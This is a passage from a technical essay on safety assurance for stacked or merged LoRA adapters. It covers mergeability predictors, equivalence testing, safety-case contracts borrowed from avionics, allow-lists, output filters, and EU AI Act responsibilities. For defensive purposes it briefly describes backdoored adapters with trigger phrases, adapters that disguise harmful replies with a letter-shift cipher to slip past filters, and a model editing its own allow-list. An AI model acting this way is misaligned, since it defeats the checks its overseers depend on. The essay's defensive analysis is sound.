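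| Combination | Change predicted by adding single effects | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Four accepted adapters on Llama | −10.6 points | −10.5 points (−9.2 in a later run) |
| Mathematics and general-language adapters on Mistral | −10.4 points | −5.1 points |
| Code and medical adapters, added to a Llama set that includes the wrong-base adapter | −0.6 points | −12.4 points |

The first prediction is very close. The second is off by 5.3 points, about twice the standard error if the errors in the four scores are independent, so chance could explain some of it. The third fails completely. The code and medical adapters barely changed the base's mathematics score when tested alone, but they lowered it by 12.4 points when the wrong-base adapter was also present. This may be because interactions grow with the size of the weight changes, according to the second-order formula, and the wrong-base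 adapter's change was by far the largest. The estimate therefore seems most useful for adapters of moderate size that an operator has already checked. Whether it works for refusals is unknown, but it is much more likely to work with refusal scores than with pass rates.

Other predictors use the models' weights or their responses to a few examples. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, fine-tuned an image classifier separately on each of 20 tasks, merged all 190 pairs of the resulting models with five methods, and recorded how much of each model's accuracy survived. They computed 28 measurements for each pair, such as the angle between the two weight changes, and fitted a weighted sum of them to rank the pairs. To test the ranking, they left out every pair that involved one task, fitted the sum on the rest, and predicted the results for the pairs they had left out.

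The correlation between predicted and actual results was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the model and merging method, so the predictor accounted for between a fifth and a half of the variation. That is useful for deciding which pairs to examine first, but a list of pairs approved this way would contain many mistakes. The most consistent warning sign was a large distance between the two models' gradients, which show how each model's error responds to small changes.

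Zhou and colleagues describe their best signals as necessary but not sufficient for a good merge. Their correlations are too low to establish that the signals are necessary, since there are probably good merges without them as well as bad merges with them. The experiment also measured only accuracy on images, and it used full fine-tunes rather than adapters.

They also disagree with *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) about whether merging well is a property of one adapter or of a pair. The answer affects how much testing is needed, because 20 adapters need only 20 measurements if the partner doesn't matter. Rahamim and colleagues trained hundreds of LoRA adapters, each to correct one factual error, and merged each with random sets of others to see how often the correction survived. Corrections survived more often when the base model had already been close to the right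 answer. The size of the weight change predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of about 0.1.

To test whether an adapter's merge partners matter, researchers took adapters whose corrections had survived every random merge and combined them with partners that merged well or badly. The corrections survived about equally often with either kind. But these adapters were selected because their corrections had survived merges with many different partners, which partly guarantees the result. A more informative test would use adapters whose corrections survived about half the time and check whether the same partners kept causing the failures. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to assume that partners matter.

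*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MergeProbe, the predictor closest to an operator's needs. MergeProbe examines an adapter after the first 10% of its training and predicts how much of the adapter's benefit a merge will keep. If the base model scores 50% on a task, the adapter alone 70% and the merge 66%, the merge has kept 16 of the 20 points gained, so its retention is 80%. MergeProbe then recommends merging the adapters, changing their mixing weights, removing a few conflicting layers, or keeping some adapters separate.

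The paper reports results for five adapters, one of them trained for safety.

| Method | Average retention | Retention of the safety adapter's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.5% | 58.3% |
| Best competing merge method | 86.7% | 81.9% |
| MergeProbe | 91.4% | 88.7% |
| MergeProbe, forced to merge everything | 80.3% | Not reported |

Tang and colleagues state that these figures come from a simulator and small pilot runs. They designed the simulator's early signals to become more informative as training goes on, so the finding that prediction improves with more training is partly an assumption. They list standard accuracy measures for the predictor, including how well it separates good merges from bad ones and how well it ranks them, but give no numerical result for either. Its accuracy on real adapters is therefore unknown.

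The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because MergeProbe kept an average of 2.4 of the five adapters separate while the others merged all five. Most of its advantage in the simulation came from this difference. When it had to merge all five, it did worse than three of the other methods.

Retention is a poor measure of safety. MergeProbe can label a merge safe if each adapter loses no more than 15% of its benefit. Suppose a base model refuses 50% of harmful requests and a safety adapter raises this to 90%. A merge that refuses 84% would keep 85% of that gain and so meet the limit, but it would fail to refuse 16% of harmful requests, up from 10% with the safety adapter alone. If a set contains only a mathematics adapter and a code adapter, their retention scores also don't measure whether the merge has damaged the base model's own refusals.

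Tang and colleagues acknowledge that scores for pairs can't rule out a conflict among three adapters, so they added a second predictor for whole sets. In the simulation, removing it lowered average retention from 91.4% to 87.2%. Such a predictor can be tested on real merges. *SimMerge* (2026), which predicts the best merging method for a given set of models, includes a test on 145 three-way and 130 four-way merges. A comparable test with refusals as the outcome would be valuable.

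For now, an operator can use predictors to decide which combinations to test first. If the operator can run adaptive tests on 40 pairs, it makes sense to spend most of them on the pairs with the highest predicted damage and the rest on pairs chosen at random. The random pairs would show how often the predictor misses a dangerous one. Approving an untested pair because its predicted damage is low would be the same mistake as trusting a low overlap with the safety subspace.

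### Showing that two adapters do not interfere

Many models comply with some harmful requests before anyone adds an adapter, so an operator often can't expect zero harmful compliance and instead needs to test whether the second adapter increases it. A common mistake is to conclude that there is no difference because the test found no statistically significant one.

Suppose a model complies with 20 of 400 requests (5%) with one adapter and 24 (6%) with a second one added. A standard test finds no significant difference, but the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 3.7, so the rate may well have risen by more than half. A smaller test would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so an operator who approved every combination that showed none would approve more of them by testing less.

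Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter, and then tries to rule out any larger change. The usual procedure, called TOST for "two one-sided tests", checks separately that the change is below the margin and above its negative. At the 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie within the margin. With a margin of 3 points, the test above is inconclusive because the interval extends to 3.7. With the same observed rates but 2,000 requests for each model, the interval would run from −0.2 to 2.2, and the tester could claim that any change was smaller than 3 points.

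The usefulness of the claim depends largely on the margin. *Don't Inoculate Everything* also compared two versions of inoculation, which gave 5 misaligned replies out of 742 and 6 out of 731. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.54 to 1.16 points. This fits within a margin of 3 points, but that margin would be useless here because it would treat a rise from 0.7% to 3.6% as no change. With a margin of half a point, the same data are inconclusive. The paper says that the low counts, the eight questions and the single training run limited its conclusions.

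*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* used TOST to test whether two safety methods interfere. Alignment pretraining selects the text for a model's first stage of training to encourage good behaviour. The study applied inoculation to two models trained this way and to an ordinary one, all with 6.9 billion weights. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% across the three models. At each of three prompt strengths, the effect of inoculation on the alignment-pretrained models was within 3 percentage points of its effect on the ordinary model.

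This is better evidence for composition than a non-significant difference, although the margin is generous. The full benefit was about 7 points, so inoculation could have lost two fifths of its effect and still passed. The results for strong inoculation are more precise than the margin requires, with 95% intervals for the final rates all between 0.1% and 0.7%. But all three models started at about 7% and ended near zero, so the effects had to be similar on this test. A harder test might show differences between the models, especially since *Conditional misalignment* found that the right prompt can bring back a behaviour that inoculation seemed to have removed.

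A developer also inoculates a model after alignment pretraining, so the second stage of training can adjust to the first. Two adapters trained separately cannot adjust to each other, so the result gives little reason to expect that they will combine equally well.

The same procedure would work for bounding the interaction between two adapters. It needs more data because the interaction depends on four measured rates: the base's, each adapter's alone, and the pair's. If all four are near 5% and each model answers its own sample of 400 requests, the 90% interval extends 3.6 points either side of the estimate, so even an observed interaction of 0 wouldn't show that the true interaction is below 3 points. With about 1,800 requests per model, a tester would have an 80% chance of showing this if there were no interaction. An operator who cares only about increases in risk can drop one of the two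 tests and use about 1,300. Giving all four models the same requests could reduce the number further, because differences in difficulty between requests would then partly cancel.

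## What would it take to argue from tested parts to a safe combination?

Measuring one interaction precisely can take more than a thousand requests to each of four models, and 20 adapters form 190 pairs. Aircraft and car makers face a similar problem because they build many products from the same components, and it would be impractical to reassess every component from scratch for each product. Their methods for reusing evidence show what an operator would need to do the same with adapters.

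### How engineers reuse evidence about components

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers traditionally write one for a complete system with fixed parts. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) proposed building it from modules, so that someone who replaces part of a system can replace the matching part of the argument. He was writing about integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share a computer. Such a system can be arranged in so many ways that writing a separate argument for each would cost far too much.

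In Kelly's scheme, each module lists its claims, the evidence and conditions behind them, and any claims it needs other modules to establish. To join two modules, an engineer matches the claims one needs with the claims the other supports, then checks that their conditions agree. If one argument assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and the other assumes 20–30°C, the modules do not fit together, even if each is sound by itself. Similarly, a test of a medical adapter on a 16-bit base does not fit with a test of a code adapter on a 4-bit base, because the base's precision is one of the conditions of each test.

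Kelly warns that joining the arguments for the parts does not produce a complete argument for the whole. His example has two applications, A and B, and four modules: one for the system, one for each application, and one for the interactions between A and B. Ideally, engineers can settle some questions about interactions once for all arrangements. For instance, if the shared computer prevents applications from overwriting each other's memory, nobody has to check this again when a new application is added. But the integrator, the organisation that assembles the parts, must still argue that the particular applications work together safely and that their arrangement follows the approved rules. How far engineers can reason about the applications separately depends on how well the computer isolates them.

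Aviation regulators accept a version of this approach. *Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes incremental certification, in which a manufacturer gets credit for evidence about a computer platform or an application before it becomes part of a finished aircraft. The guidance calls a system "composable" if adding an application does not invalidate any verified requirement of the applications already there. This form of preservation relies on robust partitioning, which must keep applications apart even when hardware fails or software contains design errors.

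The platform also comes with a usage domain, an exhaustive list of the conditions under which its guarantees hold. The integrator must show that the whole set of applications stays within that domain and that the configuration gives each application the resources it needs. Formal authorisation of the platform does not establish that it suits a particular aircraft. *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft from the American regulator, the FAA, lists the concern that independently verified parts may not behave as intended once they are all installed.

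Car makers use a similar idea, the "safety element out of context", from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. This is a component, such as a microcontroller or a piece of communications software, whose developer does not know which vehicle it will go into. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German electrical industry association, explains that the developer assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions of use and records them in a safety manual. The integrator must check that the assumed requirements match the vehicle's real ones and that every condition holds. If either check fails, the integrator must add safety measures or choose another component. The integrator must also ensure that the combination of the component and the rest of the software does not violate the vehicle's safety goals. The guideline describes several ways to separate safety-related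 software from other software, including memory-protection hardware, timers that detect a program running too long, and checks on incoming data.

An adapter developer could write a similar manual. It would state the hash of the base, the precision, the prompt format and the range of mixing weights that the tests covered. It would also have to state which other adapters an operator may load at the same time, which the developer cannot determine from component tests.

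In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) uses Concorde's tyres to explain why separation matters. In normal operation, the tyres affect the rest of the aircraft through mechanical forces and heat, and an engineer can list requirements for both. But a disintegrating tyre can puncture the fuel tanks in the wing. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on another aircraft, so an engineer has to examine it on the aircraft that will use it.

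Rushby concludes that modular certification is infeasible in general, but thinks it can work for software if a failed component can affect the others only by sending them bad data or doing its own job badly. Something outside the components has to enforce this limit, because a failed component may not stay within it. Each component also has to remain safe when its neighbours fail. A thrust reverser that uses data from the engine controller, for example, must do something safe if the data stop or become corrupt.

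Stacked adapters have no such barrier, so they resemble two programs writing to the same memory more than two programs exchanging messages.

### A contract for a base and two adapters

An operator can still use the form of these arguments. Suppose a hospital wants to stack a clinical adapter and a code adapter, and will accept a model that complies with at most 5% of harmful requests of an agreed kind. A contract for the combination could have the following five premises, with limits invented for this example.

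| Premise | Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The parts are the ones tested | None | Hashes of all the files, and a check of the base that each adapter was trained on |
| The base's risk is known | At most 2% | Tests of W₀ |
| Each adapter's added risk is bounded | At most 1 point each | Tests of W₀ + Δ₁ and W₀ + Δ₂ |
| Their interaction is bounded | At most 1 point | Unclear without running the pair |
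| The server runs only approved configurations | None | A list that the server enforces |

If R is the rate of harmful compliance and I is the interaction, then

R(W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) = R(W₀) + [R(W₀ + Δ₁) − R(W₀)] + [R(W₀ + Δ₂) − R(W₀)] + I

This equation is true for any two adapters because of how an interaction is defined. The rate for the pair is therefore at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5%. This argument is valid, unlike the inference from three passing tests to a safe combination, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise.

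**The parts.** Unless the hashes match, the other premises may describe a different model from the one the hospital runs. The test conditions must also match, as in Kelly's temperature example. In particular, the tests of each adapter must use the same mixing weight, precision and prompt format that the hospital will use.

A 2% limit on the base model's risk means little unless the contract specifies the test, since Gemma-2-9B would have met the limit on plainly worded requests but not on requests that used well-known framings. If the hospital cares about adaptive attacks, R should be the share of requests for which a search with a fixed amount of effort finds a successful attack, and the tester must spend the same effort on every model.

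The limits must also allow for sampling error, so each should be an upper confidence limit rather than the observed rate. The contract relies on four estimates: the base rate, the two added risks and the interaction. Dividing a 5% chance of error equally among them, as in the correction for testing many pairs, leaves 1.25% for each.

These limits do not allow a third adapter under the contract. Three adapters would add 3 percentage points of risk, and their three pairwise interactions could add another 3, bringing the total to 8% before any effect that appears only when all three run together. The contract must therefore name the adapters or state how many it covers.

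A runtime allow-list can support the premise that only approved configurations run. Each entry records the hashes of the base and adapters, the mixing weights, the merge method, the precision and the prompt format, including any system prompt. Before answering a request, the server compares its current configuration with the list and refuses to run if nothing matches. It should check the active weights and adapters themselves, not just their names.

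EASA's guidance requires manufacturers to treat configuration data like other software, and as rigorously as the component that uses it. That seems right for mixing weights too, since a small change in the weights made Gudipudi and colleagues' pair far more harmful. EASA also asks manufacturers to qualify a tool that generates configuration data if it could introduce an error that nothing else would detect. A script that writes the allow-list would deserve similar care.

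The server needs a safe response when it finds no match. Dropping the missing adapter and continuing would be dangerous if that adapter strengthened refusals, so any fallback must also be on the list.

An adapter that consists only of weights cannot change the check. But some file formats for weights can carry program code, and a model with access to the server's files might be able to edit the list. So the operator should accept only formats that hold just data, and keep the list where the model cannot write to it.

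### Why the interaction premise usually needs a test of the pair

Suppose the base complies with 2.0% of harmful requests, the two single-adapter models with 2.8% and 3.0%, and the pair with 4.2%. The interaction is 4.2 − 2.8 − 3.0 + 2.0 = 0.4 points, within the limit of 1. But the tester had to run the pair to find the 4.2%, and the hospital can compare that figure directly with the 5% limit. The other three results help explain where the risk comes from, but the hospital does not need them for that comparison.

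Testing the pair directly also takes less work than going through the contract and gives a more precise result. If the four rates are similar and each comes from a separate sample of the same size, the margin of error for the interaction is twice the margin for the pair's own rate.

The second-order formula can estimate the interaction from the base and the two weight changes, without running the pair. However, it has no stated limit on its error and can miss an interaction completely.

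An operator can also argue from experience with similar pairs. Suppose the operator measures the interactions in 60 of the 190 pairs, chosen at random, and none exceeds 1 point. If those measurements are exact, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 7 of the other 130 pairs exceed that limit. That may be acceptable when a bad pair would do little damage and the operator would notice it quickly. However, the sample does not identify the remaining bad pairs or cover adapters added later. Relying on it is also unsafe if an attacker can choose the pair, because each of Ding's paired adapters looked harmless when tested alone.

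So the whole difficulty with the contract lies in one premise. In avionics, partitioning provides much of the support for that premise. An operator without partitioning can change the system so that the adapters don't interact, prove that their interaction is small, or add a control that works even if the interaction is large.

### One adapter per request

If every request runs on the base with exactly one adapter, the two adapters never run together, so their weight changes don't interact. The hospital still has to work out the risk of the routed system, and the tester's records matter for that.

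If each single-adapter model complies with 3% of the test requests and the tester kept only those totals, the routed system could comply with up to 6%, as in the earlier example of bounded loss, which is over the limit. A record of which requests each model complied with could support a lower figure. Suppose each model always gives the same answer to the same request, the base complies with 2% of the requests, and each adapter adds at most 1% that the base refuses. The routed system can then comply only with requests in these three groups, or at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4%.

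This argument assumes that the server never blends adapters or lets one continue from another's cached computation, and that the tests include requests the router might send to the wrong adapter. It also assumes that the adapters do not affect each other in any other way. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* notes that components may interact through the physical system they control as well as through their official interfaces. In the hospital, adapters could interact through a shared database. The clinical adapter might write a summary into a patient's record, and that summary might later become part of the code adapter's prompt. If it contained a harmful instruction, the code adapter would receive a kind of input that its tests may not have included.

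Whether an adapter can break the separation depends on the router. If each customer's program specifies which adapter to use, the adapter's weights don't affect the choice. A router that uses the adapters' weights, as PEFT's Arrow does, gives anyone who trains an adapter some influence over which tokens that adapter receives. A malicious developer might be able to train an adapter so that the router sends it exactly the requests on which it behaves badly.

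### Weight changes with a proven bound

An operator who needs both adapters at once could accept only weight changes that provably leave enough of the refusal margin. Let s(W) be the refusal score for a request, and suppose someone proves that

|s(W + Δ) − s(W)| ≤ K‖Δ‖

whenever W is the base alone or the base with another approved adapter. Here ‖Δ‖ is the size of the weight change, and K limits how strongly a change of a given size can affect the score. Applying the bound twice gives

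s(W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≥ s(W₀) − K‖Δ₁‖ − K‖Δ₂‖

Suppose the base scores at least 1.0 on every request in the test, K is 0.5, and the operator rejects any adapter with a size above 0.8. Each adapter can then lower a score by at most 0.4, so with two adapters the score is still at least 0.2 and the model still refuses.

The earlier refusal-threshold example reached the same figure by assuming that the adapters' effects add. This bound does not need that assumption, because it applies to the second adapter even when the first is already loaded. It is the kind of adapter contract that assume-guarantee reasoning requires, and the server can enforce it by measuring an adapter's size before loading it.

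It is hard to find a value of K that is both true and small enough to be useful. Suppose each of a model's 32 layers can multiply the size of a disturbance by at most 1.5. A disturbance at the start could then grow by a factor of 1.5³², or about 430,000. To guarantee a shift of no more than 0.4 at the end, the operator would have to keep the initial disturbance below about 0.000001, and an adapter that weak would be useless. Real models usually amplify changes much less than this, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

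Restricting adapters to the last few layers would reduce the factor, to about 5 with four layers, but the adapters might then be unable to learn their tasks well. An operator could also estimate K from experiments, but the result would no longer be a proof, and the estimate would depend on having tried the right combinations. Either way, the bound covers only requests for which someone has measured the base's score.

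Projection also provides an exact guarantee that no sum of the adapters moves the model's weights along certain directions. A partial guarantee can be useful if other evidence covers the rest. Wu and colleagues describe a compiler check that rules out one class of memory error, such as using memory after a program has released it, and they rule out other errors with separate proofs. For projection, no such proof covers changes outside the protected directions.

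### Controls outside the weights

A third way to deal with the interaction is to accept that the combined model may fail and stop most of the harm outside it. Rushby describes integration frameworks as guaranteeing some properties of a system without relying on its components, which may be faulty or malicious. An operator can likewise judge filters and permissions by whether they work without relying on the model.

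A filter that reads only the request and runs on its own fixed model limits the whole system's compliance on a test, just as a safety module that reads the unmodified base does.

The filter catches a harmful exchange only if the request looks harmful. Suppose an adapter has a backdoor that makes the model explain how to produce a poison whenever a user mentions a blue bicycle. The filter would let the user's message through because it looks harmless. It would also miss bad medical advice given in reply to an honest question.

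A filter that reads the reply can catch both of those failures, but its success depends on what the adapters make the model write. Suppose an untested pair complies with 40% of harmful requests. If the filter catches 90% of the harmful replies, users receive harmful replies to 4% of those requests, which is within the 5% limit. If it catches only 80%, the figure is 8%, which exceeds it.

A tester may have measured the 90% on replies from other models, but a new pair of adapters could write in a different style or language. A malicious adapter could also make the model disguise its replies in a way that an informed user could easily reverse, for example by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet.

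To replace the interaction premise entirely, the operator would have to assume that the pair complies with every harmful request. The filter would then need to catch at least 95% of the harmful replies, including those from combinations nobody has run. Testing it only on well-behaved models would give little evidence that it can. A tester should also use models with their refusals removed, pairs like Ding's, and disguised harmful replies. This would follow Rushby's advice to check how each component behaves when its neighbours have failed. Even these tests would not prove that the filter can handle every disguise.

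The filter should have its own weights and run in a separate process. If an operator built it as another adapter on the shared base, a command that enabled every adapter could change the filter along with the model it was supposed to check.

**Permissions.** Limits on what a model can do come closest to partitioning. If the server has no outgoing network connection, the model can't send patient records to a stranger, however its adapters interact. Permissions are also explicit, so an operator can look for dangerous combinations, such as reading private records and sending messages, as Spera's method requires. But the operator must still find every route by which information could leave, and even a model with no permissions can give its user dangerous advice.

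These controls work best together. The hospital could filter requests and replies, withhold network access, and still test the stacked pair. The test would limit how often the hospital has to rely on the filters and the network restriction, which would reduce the damage from failures that the test missed.

### What should reopen the argument

Kelly distinguishes three sizes of change to a modular safety case. In his example, rewriting application A while keeping all its guarantees to other parts affects only the argument for A. If the new version interacts differently with B, the change also affects the argument about interactions. A change to the shared computer's memory management could affect every module.

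Under exclusive routing, replacing an adapter can be a local change, because the other adapter never runs with it. When adapters are stacked, engineers must always re-establish the interaction premise after a replacement, because they have no interface at which to show that the new adapter meets the same guarantees as the old one.

| Change | What the operator has to establish again |
|---|---|
| New base version | The base's risk, every adapter's added risk and every interaction |
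| New or replaced adapter | That adapter's added risk, and its interactions in every configuration that includes it |
| New mixing weight | The adapter's added risk at that strength, and its interactions |
| New merge method | The interactions, and the added risks if the method also alters single adapters |
| New precision | The base's risk, every adapter's added risk and every interaction |
| New prompt format or system prompt | The same as for a new precision |
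| New filter, or a new threshold for it | The share of harmful requests or replies that it catches |

Each changed configuration also needs a new entry in the allow-list. If the hospital has tested each combination directly instead of relying on the contract, any of the first six changes in the table means testing every affected combination again.

Changing a model's precision alters every compressed weight. A compiler makes a similar change when it translates a program into machine code. Wu and colleagues prove that their compiler preserves the safety properties they verified in the original program. An operator who compresses a model from 16 bits to 4 has no comparable proof that the model will still refuse the same requests, and needs to test it again.

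EASA expects a manufacturer to analyse the impact of each change, put the changed component back into the system and repeat the necessary tests. It also recommends that suppliers and integrators agree on how to tell each other about changes. An operator who accesses the base model through another company's service would need the same kind of agreement, since that company could replace the model without changing the model's name.

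Sometimes the argument should be reopened even though the configuration hasn't changed. If someone publishes a new jailbreak, 2% may no longer be a fair estimate of the base model's risk. The same is true if the hospital opens the system to the public after testing it for use by its staff. A serious incident should also trigger a review, because it is direct evidence that at least one premise may be false.

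### Who assesses the assembled system

An adapter's developer usually can't assess a combination because they don't know what else the operator will load. EASA makes the organisation seeking approval responsible for showing that every part fits the system, even if the part's supplier already holds an authorisation for it. ZVEI gives the same responsibility to whoever uses the component. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip manufacturer Microchip, likewise requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption about how a component will be used.

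Kelly recommends matching the boundaries between modules to those between organisations, so that everyone knows who is responsible for what. For the hospital's contract, the base's developer could supply evidence about the base's risk, and each adapter's developer evidence about the risk that adapter adds. The hospital would have to check the files, test the pair and enforce the allow-list. If it downloaded the adapters from strangers who supplied no evidence, it would have to do the developers' testing as well.

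The EU's AI Act gives a broadly similar answer for high-risk systems. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, a system's provider is responsible for deciding whether it is high-risk, under the supervision of public authorities. Another company may take on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox lists employment among the areas covered. A company that added adapters to a general assistant and used it to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for assessing the resulting system.

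It is less clear whether stacking two adapters on an already high-risk system counts as a substantial modification. The Act defines the term, roughly, as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. An operator would have a better case that the modification is not substantial if the original assessment covered a list of approved configurations. Switching between those would be a foreseen change, unlike loading a new pair.

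*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published in June by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility is divided among the companies that supply and use a system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) instead address which systems count as high-risk. Obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, rather than on 2 August 2026 as the original law required.

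The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built with them. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies such a model should count as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Training an adapter normally takes a tiny fraction of that, and merging two finished adapters involves no training. The original developer would therefore usually remain the model's provider, even though it may never have seen the adapters. Computing power is also a poor measure of how much an adapter can change a model's safety, since 30 examples were enough to train Gudipudi and colleagues' obedience adapter.
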